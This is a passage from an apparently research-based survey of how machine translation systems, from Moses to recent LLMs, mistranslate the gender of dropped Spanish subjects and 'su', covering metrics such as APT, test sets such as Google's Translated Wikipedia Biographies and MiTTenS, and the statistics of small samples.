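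Another experiment from the same year also suggests that knowing the antecedent matters most. In *Using Coreference Links to Improve Spanish-to-English Machine Translation*, Miculicich Werlen and Popescu-Belis (2017) took ten Spanish documents in which human annotators had marked which mentions referred to the same person. They then had a program revise the nouns and pronouns in Moses's translation to fit the other mentions of that person. APT rose from 0.35 to 0.59, while BLEU barely changed. In one sentence about the Indonesian politician Megawati, the translation of "su nueva tarea" changed from "his new task" to "her new task".

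Neural translation by itself did not solve the problem in 2017. On the same ten documents, *Using context to improve the machine translation of nouns and pronouns* (Popescu-Belis, Pu and colleagues, 2017) reports an APT of 0.37 for a commercial neural system, against 0.35 for Moses. A sentence from their material describes a film in which a young Parisian man looks for a Romani singer because "su fallecido padre escuchaba siempre sus canciones" (his late father always listened to her songs). The system translated both possessives as "his", although the second refers to the singer. A year later, Miculicich, Ram and colleagues (2018), in *Document-Level Neural Machine Translation with Hierarchical Attention Networks*, let a neural model use the three preceding sentences, with no separate coreference program. Its pronoun accuracy on Spanish-English news rose from 47.22% to 49.59%, again not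 broken down by gender.

### What APT misjudges

APT treats the human translation as the only correct version, though it is one of several. Miculicich Werlen and Popescu-Belis checked their score against human judgments of 1,498 French translations of the English pronouns "it" and "they". The judges accepted 84% of the pronouns that matched the human translation according to APT, but also 26% of those that differed from it and 53% of those with no counterpart in it. These errors largely cancelled out in the average scores for seven translation systems, where the correlation between APT and the judges was above 0.99.

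Guillou and Hardmeier (2018) rated APT less favorably in *Automatic Reference-Based Evaluation of Pronoun Translation Misses the Point*. They compared APT with the judgments of two native French speakers on eight systems' translations of 250 pronouns. The correlation was lower, about 0.91, and APT disagreed with the judges in 23.7% of the 1,994 cases that allowed a comparison. The disagreement rate was 9% where APT found identical pronouns and 46% where it found incompatible ones. Its matches are therefore fairly reliable, but its mismatches are wrong almost half the time. APT also ranked both neural systems in the test below a rule-based one, while the judges ranked both above it. Guillou and Hardmeier recommend using APT only to confirm matches and having a person check everything else, or else testing a narrow problem with sentences written for the purpose.

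Only part of this applies to Spanish and English. One major cause does not. French has a masculine and a feminine word for a bicycle ("vélo" and "bicyclette"), so "il" and "elle" can both be right, but Merkel's gender is the same in any translation. Rephrasing, another cause, does apply, as "this mood" shows. Luong and colleagues also checked APT directly on Spanish. In a small test with correct antecedents, APT counted 11 of 64 translations of "su" as wrong, but a human judge accepted 8 of those 11. APT's score was 83%, while the judge would have given 95%.

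APT also gives the same score of zero to "his mood", which misgenders a woman, and to "her mood", which is correct. A rise in APT therefore need not mean fewer gender mistranslations, and a system could lose points without misgendering anyone.

Other researchers made similar complaints about APT. *Can Your Context-Aware MT System Pass the DiP Benchmark Tests?* (2020) calls it unfair to expect an exact match with the reference and objects to the manual work that pronoun lists require. *Evaluating Pronominal Anaphora in Machine Translation* (2019) discusses an alternative in which researchers write pairs of sentences, one with the right pronoun and one with a wrong one, and count how often a system picks the right one. Despite this criticism, *A Case Study on Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation with Multi-Task Learning* (2024) still used APT to compare German-English systems, some of which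 scored less than one point apart.

### "His" and "her" for "su"

Luong and colleagues also used APT, but they published a full count of the English pronouns Moses wrote for "su", paired with those in the human translation. These counts make it possible to calculate accuracy by gender, which they did not do in their paper.

Luong and colleagues used a different method from Rios and Tuggener. CorZu marked each pronoun with its antecedent's gender and number, and with whether the antecedent was a person. For each marked pronoun, Moses looked up the probability of each English pronoun in a separate table. Luong and colleagues had built this table from CorZu's guesses, weighting each possible antecedent by its score, so it contained CorZu's mistakes. Even for a written "ella" that CorZu had linked to one woman, the table gave "she" a probability of only 0.41 and "it" 0.26.

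The test set of 13,000 sentences had 6,134 of the pronouns they studied, but CorZu found an antecedent for only 2,286. They scored only those, since both versions of Moses treated the rest alike. The number of pronouns that matched the human translation rose from 1,055 (46%) to 1,096 (48%). In about 360 cases the human translation had no pronoun at all, so even a perfect system could not have scored much above 84%.

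In the count for "su", each row is the pronoun in the human translation, which is treated as correct, and each column is Moses's output.

| Correct pronoun | "its" | "his" | "her" | "their" | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without coreference** | | | | | | |
| its | 499 | 97 | 2 | 80 | 678 | 74% |
| his | 66 | 224 | 1 | 28 | 319 | 70% |
| her | 6 | 24 | 9 | 9 | 48 | 19% |
| their | 166 | 70 | 1 | 148 | 385 | 38% |
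| **With coreference** | | | | | | |
| its | 463 | 165 | 2 | 80 | 710 | 65% |
| his | 28 | 273 | 2 | 19 | 322 | 85% |
| her | 4 | 21 | 13 | 5 | 43 | 30% |
| their | 87 | 60 | 2 | 220 | 369 | 60% |

Without coreference, Moses got 224 of the 319 instances of "his" in the human translation right, but only 9 of the 48 instances of "her". It wrote "his" for 24 of those 48, and made the opposite mistake, "her" for a man, once. It wrote "her" only 13 times, and 9 of those were right. Precision for "her" was therefore high and recall low, as expected from a masculine default, and its F1 was about 30%, against 61% for "his".

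Coreference raised accuracy from 70% to 85% for men and from 19% to 30% for women. The gender gap in accuracy widened slightly, from about 51 to 55 points.

The men gained mainly because Moses wrote "its" in place of "his" less often, in 28 cases instead of 66. That error is about whether the owner is a person, so correcting it has nothing to do with gender. Counting only the cases where Moses wrote either "his" or "her", it was right for nearly all the men both times, while the women went from 9 of 33 (27%) to 13 of 34 (38%), which narrowed the gap from 72 points to 61. Both calculations are legitimate. The first includes every way of getting the possessive wrong, and the second isolates the confusion of women with men, which still affected 21 of the 43 women's possessives.

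In Luong and colleagues' table, coreference raised the number of correct translations of "su" from 880 to 969, although they write that it made the translation of "su" poorer. Only "its" got worse, because CorZu often labelled organizations and other things as people. The gain of 89 for "su" is larger than the gain of 41 for all pronouns together. If both counts follow the same rules, there must have been about 48 fewer correct translations of the remaining pronouns, such as "él" and "ella".

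To test how many of the errors came from CorZu, Luong and colleagues chose 168 sentences with 64 cases of "su" and asked a native Spanish speaker to mark the correct antecedents. Matches with the human translation rose from 31 to 53. In the resulting table, all 23 cases of "her" and all 20 cases of "his" were right. The table leaves out five translations whose pronoun differed from the reference, and these could include a "her" translated as some other word, though not as "his".

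### How much 48 cases of "her" can bear

Percentages from such small groups are imprecise. A 95% interval gives the range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with an observed count. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives the following intervals for these counts.

| | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "his", without coreference | 224 of 319 | 70% | 65 to 75% |
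| "his", with coreference | 273 of 322 | 85% | 80 to 88% |
| "her", without coreference | 9 of 48 | 19% | 10 to 32% |
| "her", with coreference | 13 of 43 | 30% | 19 to 45% |
| "her", correct antecedents | 23 of 23 | 100% | 86 to 100% |

The gender gap is clear, since the intervals for men and women are far apart. The improvement for men is also clear. The improvement for women is only four more correct pronouns, and the two intervals overlap so much that it could be due to chance. The total also fell from 48 to 43, presumably because the table includes only translations in which both versions had one of the four pronouns. Out of the original 48, the 13 correct cases would be 27%.

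The three-point widening of the gap is not statistically significant, since its margin of error is about 19 points in either direction. In *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, Ethayarajh (2020) used a deliberately cautious formula to calculate that a test would need 11,903 examples to establish a 5-point difference with 95% confidence, even with equal numbers in both groups. Luong and colleagues had 367 possessives that referred to a man or a woman, and only 48 of those referred to women.

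Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat each pronoun as a separate trial. In the news commentaries, many of the women's possessives may belong to a few prominent women. Merkel's article alone had 17 possessives, and when CorZu fails to find a gender for "Merkel", several of them go wrong together. In that case, the number of different women in the texts limits the evidence, and neither paper reports it.

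The perfect score with correct antecedents comes from an unusual selection, in which 23 of the 53 matching possessives (43%) were "her", compared with about 3% in the larger test. The score supports only the conclusion that Moses almost always writes "her" when the marker is right. It does not measure how often a program will get the marker right in ordinary text.

Measuring an accuracy near 30% to within 5 points takes roughly 320 cases. At the rate of 48 in 13,000 sentences, finding that many cases involving women would mean translating some 87,000 sentences of news commentary. Choosing texts about women, as Rios and Tuggener did with their three articles, requires less translation.

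## Predicting the missing pronoun with a separate model, 2020 and after

The 2017 markers often failed because the coreference program could not identify the person the dropped pronoun referred to. In 2020, Webster and Pitler of Google instead trained a neural network to predict the missing pronoun's gender. Its F1 for dropped feminine pronouns in Spanish was 92%, compared with 30 to 51% for neural translation models.

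### Labels from another language

The network was BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT analyzes text but does not generate it. Its developers hid some of the words in a huge collection of text and trained the network to fill the blanks from the words on either side. This taught it which words tend to go together, including names, pronouns and adjective endings. Other developers can fine-tune BERT for a narrower task by training it further on examples with the right answers attached. BERT can also guess a gender without fine-tuning, for example by comparing the probabilities of "él" and "ella" in a blank before "perdió". Without fine-tuning, it scored 54 to 71%.

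Fine-tuning needs thousands of dropped subjects with the right gender attached, and ordinary Spanish text doesn't supply the answers. Webster and Pitler produced them automatically by going through another language, a pivot. Using English as the pivot for illustration, the procedure could work like this:

1. Take a Spanish passage, "Ana llegó tarde. Perdió su tren.", and its English counterpart, "Ana arrived late. She missed her train."
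2. Match the words. "Perdió" corresponds to "missed", whose subject is "she".
3. Label the dropped subject of "perdió" as feminine.
4. Discard the English and keep the Spanish passage with its label as a training example.

Nobody has to read the passage, so a program can repeat this on all the available text. With that much text, it can skip any passage whose English has no subject pronoun where the Spanish dropped one ("Ana arrived late and missed her train"). A pivot text with the wrong pronoun would be a worse problem. Machine translations made one sentence at a time would introduce their own masculine default into the labels, and the classifier would learn it.

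In translation research, "pivot" more often means a bridge language. The system translates the source text into the bridge language, then translates the result into the target language. *Gender Lost In Translation* (2023) compares this method with direct translation and examines how well gender is preserved when English, German or Spanish is the bridge. Bridging can lose information, since Spanish "médica" becomes English "doctor", which shows no gender. The labelling method uses the same difference between languages to gain information, because the pivot's pronoun shows a gender that the Spanish verb does not.

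### What an F1 of 30 to 51% means

An F1 score does not fix how many women a system finds, but if precision is known, recall follows:

recall = F1 × precision / (2 × precision − F1)

A masculine default usually goes with high precision for "she". Suppose that nine in ten of a system's "she" outputs are correct.

| | F1, dropped feminine pronouns | Women found per 100, if precision is 90% |
|---|---|---|
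| Neural translation models | 30–51% | 18–36 |
| BERT without fine-tuning | 54–71% | 39–59 |
| BERT after fine-tuning | 92% | 94 |

The last column is calculated from an assumed precision. For the translation models, the assumption makes little difference. At a precision of 70%, they would find 19 to 40 women. At the low end of that range, a system fails to write "she" for about four women in five.

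The 92% is harder to apply to other texts because F1 depends on the proportion of women in the test. Suppose a classifier recognizes 94% of the women and wrongly labels 10% of the men as women. On a test with equal numbers of each, its F1 for women is 92%. In the 2017 news test, women owned only 13% of the things marked "his" or "her". With that mix, more of the classifier's "she" predictions would be about men, and its F1 would drop to 72% even though its error rates for men and women hadn't changed. Measuring the gender gap would also require a score for masculine pronouns.

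The 92% is also not comparable with the 65% that the coreference program CorZu reached on dropped subjects in 2017. CorZu had to link each subject to the right earlier mentions, while the classifier only had to predict the right gender. If a text mentions two women, linking the subject to the wrong one counts as an error for CorZu, but the classifier is correct as long as it predicts feminine. Gender is enough to translate the subject as "she".

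### Giving the label to the translator

Webster and Pitler then fed the classifier's labels to a neural translation model that still works one sentence at a time. The task was divided the same way in 2017. The model can translate "Perdió su tren." without seeing "Ana llegó tarde." because the label supplies the missing gender. Because each sentence is translated separately, computers can also translate all the sentences of a document in parallel. Webster and Pitler report in their abstract that the labels improve pronoun translation, but they do not state there by how much.

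Translation in the other direction provides separate evidence that neural systems can use such labels. *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It* (2020) tested systems trained on data with gender labels by adding similar labels to English sentences that name people by occupation. Accuracy on the occupation's gender rose sharply. Labels from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, worked almost as well as correct ones. Each sentence had only one pronoun, though, and the experimenters caution that automatic labelling might work less well with several. "Perdió su tren" needs two decisions, one for the subject and one for "su".

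The classifier's mistakes also carry over into the translation, because a translation model trained to follow its labels will write "she" for "feminine" even when the label is wrong. A classifier that can only output "masculine" or "feminine" will choose one even when the text contains no cue.

### Correcting finished translations from Japanese

Another option is to correct the translation system's output without changing the system itself. *Repairing Pronouns in Translation with BERT-Based Post-Editing* (Pryzant, 2021) tried this for Japanese, which also drops pronouns. A Japanese sentence meaning "Elected in 1997" can become "She was elected", "He was elected", "I was elected" or "We were elected", depending on the sentence before it.

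Pryzant first measured how serious the problem was by running Google Translate on the opening paragraph of the Japanese Wikipedia page for each person on *Time* magazine's 2019 list of the 100 most influential people. Of the critical errors, meaning those in translations rated 1 or 2 out of 5, 62% involved pronouns, with 33% missing and 29% wrong. Pryzant chose biographies, which are full of pronouns, to show the problem at its largest. The 29% includes errors of person as well as gender. The translations called the tennis player Naomi Osaka "he" and had the basketball player LeBron James recounting his career as "I".

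In a second test, Pryzant measured whether readers care about pronoun errors. He took translations with wrong pronouns and made two repaired versions of each. One had the right pronouns. The other kept the wrong pronouns but had enough random other words corrected to give the same BLEU score. Professional bilingual raters compared each version with the original on a five-point scale. Although the two versions had equal BLEU scores, correcting the pronouns improved the ratings by 0.57 points (±0.13), while the random corrections changed them by −0.17 (±0.23), which is indistinguishable from zero. The comparison may somewhat overstate the benefit of correcting pronouns, because the random corrections inserted pieces of a human translation into a machine one, which could read awkwardly.

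The correction program has three parts. A BERT classifier reads the Japanese sentence and the four before it. BERT turns this text into a list of numbers, *b*, and a layer of learned weights, *W*, converts the list into a probability for each of six pronouns ("I", "you", "he", "she", "they", "we"):

p = softmax(Wᵀb)

The softmax function makes the scores positive and makes them add up to 1. An editing program then replaces the pronoun in the English translation and adjusts the verb. Finally, a language model checks the new sentence and cancels the change if the sentence has become too improbable.

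On 10,000 test sentences from Wikipedia articles about Kyoto, the program changed only about 93 translations (0.93%), and raters scored those 21% higher than before. In a second test, on film and television subtitles, it changed 10 to 17% of the translations, depending on the translation system, but BLEU rose by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. The program changed 11% of the output even for one system that received the preceding sentences along with each sentence it translated.

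The editor replaces pronouns and is not designed to add them, so it leaves untouched the missing pronouns that made up a third of the critical errors in the biographies. The classifier was also much worse on women:

| Kyoto test | Share of cases | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "he" | 78.2% | 92% | 88% | 90% |
| "she" | 6.2% | 72% | 52% | 60% |

A separate classifier can learn the masculine bias it is supposed to correct. In the web pages and Wikipedia articles that Pryzant used, masculine pronouns far outnumber feminine ones, and the classifier often confused the two. Among the worst-rated translations, 18% showed what Pryzant calls model bias, such as "he" for female politicians. In another 18%, the classifier misread the context. In one of these, it predicted "she" for a man named Naoe Takegawa, apparently because one character of his name was common in women's names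 in earlier centuries.

Its F1 of 60% for "she" is far below the 92% for Spanish. The language, training data, number of possible answers and mix of cases all differ, so the two scores can't show which method is better.

### Systems that read the whole passage

Both classifiers gave a translation system information that was missing from its input. The input to current systems can usually include that information. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (2026) describes LLMs trained further on translation as the state of the art, and one LLM in a 2026 coreference competition accepted up to 200,000 word pieces of input, about the length of a novel. A model that uses the context in its input does not need a label from a separate program.

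*Translate With Care*, a 2025 test of translation into English, found that models had trouble choosing the pronoun that fit the clues in the text. Manna and colleagues studied translation from English and found that LLM translators were not generally more accurate on gender than earlier neural systems, despite being larger.

The closest recent study of dropped pronouns concerns Chinese. *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?* (Li, Chen and He, 2026) tested seven LLMs on 172 Chinese documents containing 3,607 "zero pronouns", places where Chinese leaves out a pronoun. For translation, two native Chinese speakers fluent in English judged whether the English correctly conveyed each of 269 zero pronouns in 120 passages. Li and colleagues had first tried an automatic score, but it required a pronoun every time, and a name or noun is often the better translation. LLM judges were also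 unreliable.

The models translated the passages under three conditions: plain Chinese, plain Chinese with a warning that it contained zero pronouns, and Chinese with the position of every zero pronoun marked.

| Zero pronouns translated correctly | Plain text | With a warning | With positions marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.3% | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 38.5% | 39.8% | 63.0% |
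| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.6% | 47.2% | 65.4% |
| o4-mini | 38.1% | 50.4% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.6% | 54.9% | 79.0% |

From plain text, all seven models got between 35 and 44% right, and size hardly mattered. The last two models in the table, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, gained most from the warning and the marks. They evidently could translate many of these pronouns but did not do so unprompted. The models were also poor at finding zero pronouns. When asked to mark every one in a text, the best model had an F1 of 38%, and the smallest 3%. Models that were better at finding them also tended to be more accurate after the warning (a correlation of 0.96 across the seven models).

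More context did not always help. In the tasks other than translation, Li and colleagues varied the context given to two of the models from one to four sentences on each side of the gap. DeepSeek-V3.2 got better at finding gaps as the context grew, while the largest Qwen model mostly did not improve and got worse on some tasks.

### From Chinese to Spanish

These percentages probably make Spanish look harder than it is. Chinese verbs, unlike Spanish ones, have no endings for person or number, so a missing subject could be "I", "you", "he" or "they", and Chinese can drop objects as well. Missing subjects are much easier to find in Spanish, since a program only has to notice that a verb has none. The Chinese test that marked where pronouns were missing is therefore the closer comparison, though the models still had to work out person and number.

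Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2026), in *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, report a competition in which programs had to find dropped pronouns and link them to earlier mentions. On Spanish, the best program reached an F1 of 93%, as did an LLM fine-tuned for the task. Novák and colleagues point out that verb endings are often enough to restore the missing pronoun in languages like Spanish.

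Claude Haiku 4.5, the only LLM in the competition without fine-tuning, scored 5% on the same Spanish task. It had only instructions and three worked examples, and it marked almost none of the dropped pronouns (3% recall). Marking a missing word with a special symbol is an unusual request, and a model that fails at it may still translate the sentence correctly. But most people who translate with an LLM don't fine-tune it, so the 93% doesn't apply to them.

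The Chinese study is also limited by its models. All seven date from 2025, and Li and colleagues used the smaller "mini" versions of OpenAI's models and left out the newest ones to save money. The best systems of late 2026 may do considerably better.

Spanish and Chinese share the gender part of the problem, since verbs in neither language show the subject's gender. Neither Li and colleagues nor Novák and colleagues scored women and men separately, and the competition did not involve translation. A program could earn full marks in the competition by correctly linking every dropped subject in an article to "Merkel", and a translator using those links could still write "he" throughout.

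## Google's translated biographies and accuracy over whole passages

In June 2021 Google released the Translated Wikipedia Biographies, a test set for scoring the English translation itself, over passages long enough to contain the gender cue. It contains the openings of 138 English Wikipedia articles, with professional translations into Spanish and German. A researcher gives a translation system the Spanish and checks whether each "he", "she", "his" or "her" in the output fits the person the article is about. Kellie Webster, one of the set's four authors, had worked on the classifier for dropped Spanish subjects a year earlier.

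### Marie Curie, pronoun by pronoun

Stella, a product manager for Google Translate, used short passages to illustrate the problem. Each opens with "Marie Curie nació en Varsovia" (Marie Curie was born in Warsaw), and the next sentence refers to her without naming her.

| Second sentence | Faulty translation | Correct pronoun |
|---|---|---|
| Recibió el Premio Nobel en 1903 y en 1911. | He received the Nobel Prize in 1903 and in 1911. | She |
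| Su carrera profesional fue desarrollada en Francia. | His professional career was developed in France. | Her |

The first error comes from a dropped subject and the second from "su". The feminine ending of "desarrollada" doesn't show whether "su" means "his" or "her", because it agrees with the feminine noun "carrera" (career) and would be the same in a man's biography.

Another of Stella's sentences, "Fue la primera persona en recibir dos premios Nobel en distintas especialidades" (She was the first person to receive two Nobel Prizes in different specialties), contains a misleading gender cue. "La primera persona" is feminine only because the noun "persona" always is. A Spanish biography would call the American chemist Linus Pauling, who also won Nobel Prizes in two fields, "la segunda persona" to do so. A program that treated "la" as a cue to the subject's gender would happen to be right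 about Curie but would get Pauling's gender wrong.

Stella also gives examples of translation from English into Spanish. "The distinguished scientist", in a sentence following Curie's name, became the masculine "El distinguido científico". *Slator*, a translation trade publication, tried this sentence soon after the release. It reported in *Google Translation Machine Translation Gender Bias* that Google Translate still produced the masculine form in Spanish and also produced one in German.

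### 126 people and 12 groups

Google chose biographies because they are well written, refer to their subjects in the third person and often name the person only at the start. Each passage has 8 to 15 connected sentences about one subject. According to Stella, the team chose nine occupations, some stereotypically female, some stereotypically male and some neither. For each occupation, they randomly picked one woman and one man from each of seven world regions, which gives 126 people. They then added 12 rock bands and sports teams.

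Austermann, Linch and colleagues report in *Translated Wikipedia Biographies*, the data card for the set, that they drew the 138 subjects from a sample of 2,000, with no more than three from any country. The percentages they list by country add up to about 26 people in Europe and 10 in North America, whereas Stella's even grid would put 18 in each region. The card groups countries by region only for readability, so the team may have drawn the regions differently when it chose the people.

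Human annotators labelled each person as female or male from words in the English article such as "she", "son" or "father", rather than guessing from a name or photograph.

The balance between women and men makes the set efficient. Its 63 passages about women contain between 504 and 945 sentences, nearly all about the woman in question. References to individual women are much rarer in ordinary news commentary.

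### From one passage to two accuracies

Stella describes the scoring only in outline. Since the subject's gender is known, one can calculate how often the gendered words that refer to the subject, mostly pronouns in English, are right.

Suppose Stella's sentences about Curie form one short passage, and a program translates it one sentence at a time and mistakes "la primera persona" for a cue.

| Spanish | Program's English | Score |
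|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie nació en Varsovia. | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | no pronoun |
| Fue la primera persona en recibir dos premios Nobel en distintas especialidades. | She was the first person… | right |
| Recibió el Premio Nobel en 1903 y en 1911. | He received… | wrong |
| Su carrera profesional fue desarrollada en Francia. | His professional career… | wrong |

One of the three pronouns is right, so accuracy for this woman is 33%. Suppose the program also translates a passage about Pauling that differs only in the name, places, dates and "segunda". It would write "She", "He" and "His" again, and accuracy for the man would be 67%. The two figures add up to 100% because the program chooses the same pronouns in both passages, and each is right in exactly one of them. In the real set, the women's and men's passages differ in wording, so the sum could be somewhat higher or lower,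 but a program that ignores context still can't do well on both.

To calculate accuracy by gender, a researcher has to combine the 63 passages for each gender, and the method can affect the result. Suppose a program gets all 12 pronouns right in one woman's biography and all 4 wrong in another's. Pooling the pronouns gives 12 out of 16, or 75%, while averaging the scores of the two passages gives 50%. Pooling gives more weight to people whose biographies use more pronouns, while averaging counts each person equally. Stella doesn't say which method Google used.

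A stricter score would count a passage as correct only if every pronoun in it is right. This is closer to what a reader needs, because a biography that switches from "she" to "he" halfway is confusing even if most of its pronouns are correct. If a program gets 95% of pronouns right and its errors are scattered at random, it would get every pronoun right in only about 60% of passages with ten pronouns (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The share could be higher because errors tend to cluster, since a program that misjudges a name will probably repeat the mistake.

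A translation may contain no pronoun where one is expected, which affects any of these scores. "Curie received the Nobel Prize" is a good translation and "Received the Nobel Prize" is a bad one, but neither contains a gendered pronoun to count. The score therefore needs a count of missing subjects beside it.

The other complication is that biographies also mention parents, spouses and rivals. In an article about Marie Curie, "he" is correct wherever it refers to her husband, Pierre. A program that counts masculine pronouns would mark it as an error, so somebody has to check whom each pronoun refers to. Robinson and colleagues avoided this problem in *MiTTenS*, which reuses some of the biographies only for translation out of English. For translation into English, they used only passages with a single gendered person, which a program can score by scanning for pronouns.

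### Why the test includes rock bands

All 126 people in the set take "he" or "she". If the test covered only these people, a program could score well by treating every dropped third-person subject as a person, and developers who chose models by score would favor such programs. Stella calls the result over-triggering, in which a model rewarded for gendered pronouns learns to produce them where they don't belong.

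A made-up example is "La banda se formó en 1998. Publicó su primer álbum dos años después." A good translation of the second sentence is "It released its first album two years later" or "They released their first album two years later". "Publicó" and "su" would be the same if the subject were a solo singer. A program that overuses gendered pronouns may write "He released his first album", or "She released her first album" because "banda" is a feminine noun.

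For the 12 groups, any "he", "she", "his" or "her" that refers to the group is an error, so the scorer does not need to decide which gender is right. Stella reports that these passages revealed cases of over-triggering but gives no number. Moses made a similar error in 2017, when CorZu's labels led it to write "his" for "its" more often.

A test of twelve passages can reveal the problem but is too small to rule it out. Even if a program made no such error in any of them, the 95% Wilson interval for its true error rate would extend up to 24% of passages.

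It is also unclear whether Google used the articles about groups only for testing. Austermann and colleagues say the whole set is for testing, but Google's case study describes articles about groups as material to train models not to produce gendered pronouns wrongly, though that may be loose wording. If Google did train on the same 12 articles, a good score on them would be weak evidence of accuracy on other bands and teams.

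### A 67% reduction, from an unknown starting point

Google built the set to compare its older models, which translated sentence by sentence, with a new "context-aware" model that also used the surrounding sentences. The case study reports that context-aware models made 67% fewer gender errors. Stella gives the same figure for translation into English but credits it to "the gender datasets", so it may not come from the biographies alone. In Stella's example, an excerpt from a biography of Curie, the older model used masculine pronouns throughout the second paragraph, and the new one used feminine pronouns.

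Neither account gives the starting error rate, so readers can't tell how often the newer model still gets pronouns wrong in translated biographies. A 67% reduction would leave about 20% wrong if the older model got 60% wrong, but 2% if it got 6% wrong.

Google also did not publish separate figures for women and men. Suppose the set had 100 pronouns for women and 100 for men, and that errors fell from 60 to 20. The table shows one way the 60 errors could have been split between women and men, and two ways the remaining 20 could have been.

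| | Errors about women | Errors about men | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 55 | 5 | 50 points |
| New model, errors evenly spread | 10 | 10 | 0 points |
| New model, all errors about women | 20 | 0 | 20 points |

Without separate error counts for women and men, it is unclear whether the gap between them closed. Earlier results suggest that the older model probably had a strong masculine default. If so, most of its errors were about women, and total errors could not have fallen by two-thirds without a large improvement for them. The gap could have widened only if the older model also made many errors about men, for example if 35 errors about women and 25 about men became 20 and 0. That is possible but unlikely.

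Gete and Etchegoyhen (2024) published the kind of breakdown that Google left out. In *Does Context Help Mitigate Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation?*, they compared models given one sentence with models also given the sentence before it. For translation from English into German, they used *MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022), a test of translation out of English with equal numbers of women and men. For each English sentence, they checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to a correct translation or to one with the wrong gender.

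| English to German, correct translation preferred | One sentence | With the preceding sentence |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 54.18% | 69.27% |
| Men | 92.00% | 91.45% |
| Women | 16.36% | 47.09% |
| Women in stereotypically female professions | 17.33% | 56.00% |
| Women in stereotypically male professions | 18.00% | 40.00% |

By Google's way of reporting, this is a reduction in errors of about one-third. The whole gain was in cases about women, but even with context the model got fewer than half of those right. Context helped most with women in professions where people expect to find them. Without context, the model did almost equally well on women in other professions, but with context the difference was 16 points. Choosing between two ready-made translations is easier than writing one. When the models wrote their own German, the share of women's cases with a correct form and no incorrect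 one rose from 4.91% to 22.91%.

Stella suggests using Google's set to make the same comparison across its nine occupations, but Google published no results by occupation. With seven women in each, the comparison could detect only very large differences.

Gete and Etchegoyhen also tested adding a sentence that contains no gender cue. They used parliamentary texts translated from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, into Spanish. Without context, the model preferred the correct translation in 90% of the masculine cases and 10% of the feminine ones. When it also saw the preceding Basque sentence, the figures were 98% and 2%. Total accuracy was 50% both times, so it did not reflect this shift toward the masculine. Gete and Etchegoyhen attribute the shift to the extra sentence identifying the text as political, a domain where the Spanish in the model's training data is mostly masculine. Replacing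 it with a sentence from a TED talk, also without a cue, gave 88% and 12%, which supports their explanation.

Google's biographies can't reveal this effect because almost every passage starts by naming the person it describes. They measure how a system uses context that indicates the person's gender.

### How far the scores carry over to other texts

The Spanish in the set is a translation, and Google instructed the translators to concentrate on sentences that drop the pronoun so that the test would contain as many difficult cases as possible. The set can therefore be used to measure how a system handles dropped subjects, but not how often it encounters them.

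Translated Spanish also tends to follow the English it came from. Stella's sentence "Su carrera profesional fue desarrollada en Francia" may be an example, since its passive is natural in English but rather stiff in Spanish. A Spanish biographer would more likely write "Desarrolló su carrera profesional en Francia" (She developed her professional career in France). That version has a dropped subject as well as "su", so the translator has two pronouns to get right instead of one. Spanish that follows English sentence structure is probably easier to translate back into English than Spanish written from scratch.

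In *OCCGEN*, Costa-jussà, Basta and colleagues also built a test from Wikipedia biographies, but their program collected articles about the same people in English, Spanish, Russian and Arabic and matched sentences with the same meaning. Much of the Spanish may therefore be original text rather than a translation. However, the test consists of matched sentences, not continuous passages, so it can't show whether a system uses a name from three sentences earlier. Machine translations tended to be worse for women than for men, especially when English was one of the two languages, and a human evaluation confirmed this.

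Costa-jussà and colleagues also criticize Google's set for covering only two language pairs, nine occupations and two genders. Austermann and colleagues acknowledge the lack of non-binary people and attribute it to a shortage of suitable Wikipedia articles. Without non-binary people in the set, the test can't detect a system that changes a non-binary person's "they" to "he" or "she".

The task is easier because each passage has one main subject. A program could infer the subject's gender from the first name, use the matching pronoun throughout, and score close to 100% without any coreference resolution. It would fail on a text that alternates between Marie and Pierre Curie, where "Recibió el Premio Nobel" could refer to either of them. Testing whether a system can tell the two apart requires passages with two people of different genders. The set also lacks pairs of passages that differ only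 in the subject's gender, like those Manna and colleagues used to find out whether a model relies on the cue or on a stereotype.

As in the 2017 tests, the number of different women limits the precision of the scores, and here there are 63. If a system translated 57 of the 63 women's passages without a gender error (90%), the 95% interval would run from 81% to 96%. That is precise enough to reveal a strong masculine default but not to rank two good systems.

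For current LLMs, the most serious weakness is that the texts are public. The correct English translation of each Spanish passage is the opening of a Wikipedia article, which Google collected in late 2020, and the Spanish has been downloadable since June 2021. A model's web training data may include both. The model could then reproduce the English from memory or use a memorized fact, such as that Marie Curie was a woman. Human translators legitimately use such knowledge too, but it doesn't help with a letter about an unknown woman named Ana. For this reason, Robinson and colleagues used computer-generated biographies of invented people in *MiTTenS*. Austermann and colleagues planned no new versions of the set, so the problem grows as developers train on more recent copies of the web.

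There appear to be no published scores from 2025 or 2026 for translating the Spanish biographies into English, so the 67% figure from 2021 is still the main one for this dataset. Current LLMs can read all 15 sentences of a passage at once and would probably make far fewer errors than Google's models did in 2021. A new test would have to keep Google's design but replace the famous names with unknown ones to show that the improvement came from reading the passage and not from what the model had already learned about the person.

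## MiTTenS, a test of gender mistranslation that exposed a weakness in Spanish

The biographies have two drawbacks as a test. Somebody has to check whom each pronoun refers to, and a model may have learned about the people in training. In 2024 Robinson and colleagues at Google, including Stella, published MiTTenS ("Misgendered in Translation Test Set"), which largely avoids both problems. It contains 3,632 passages in 26 languages, from Spanish and Chinese to Oromo and Lingala, each with a translation into or out of English. The passages form 13 evaluation sets. Six test translation out of English, and the other seven, with 1,744 passages, test translation into English.

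### One gendered person per passage

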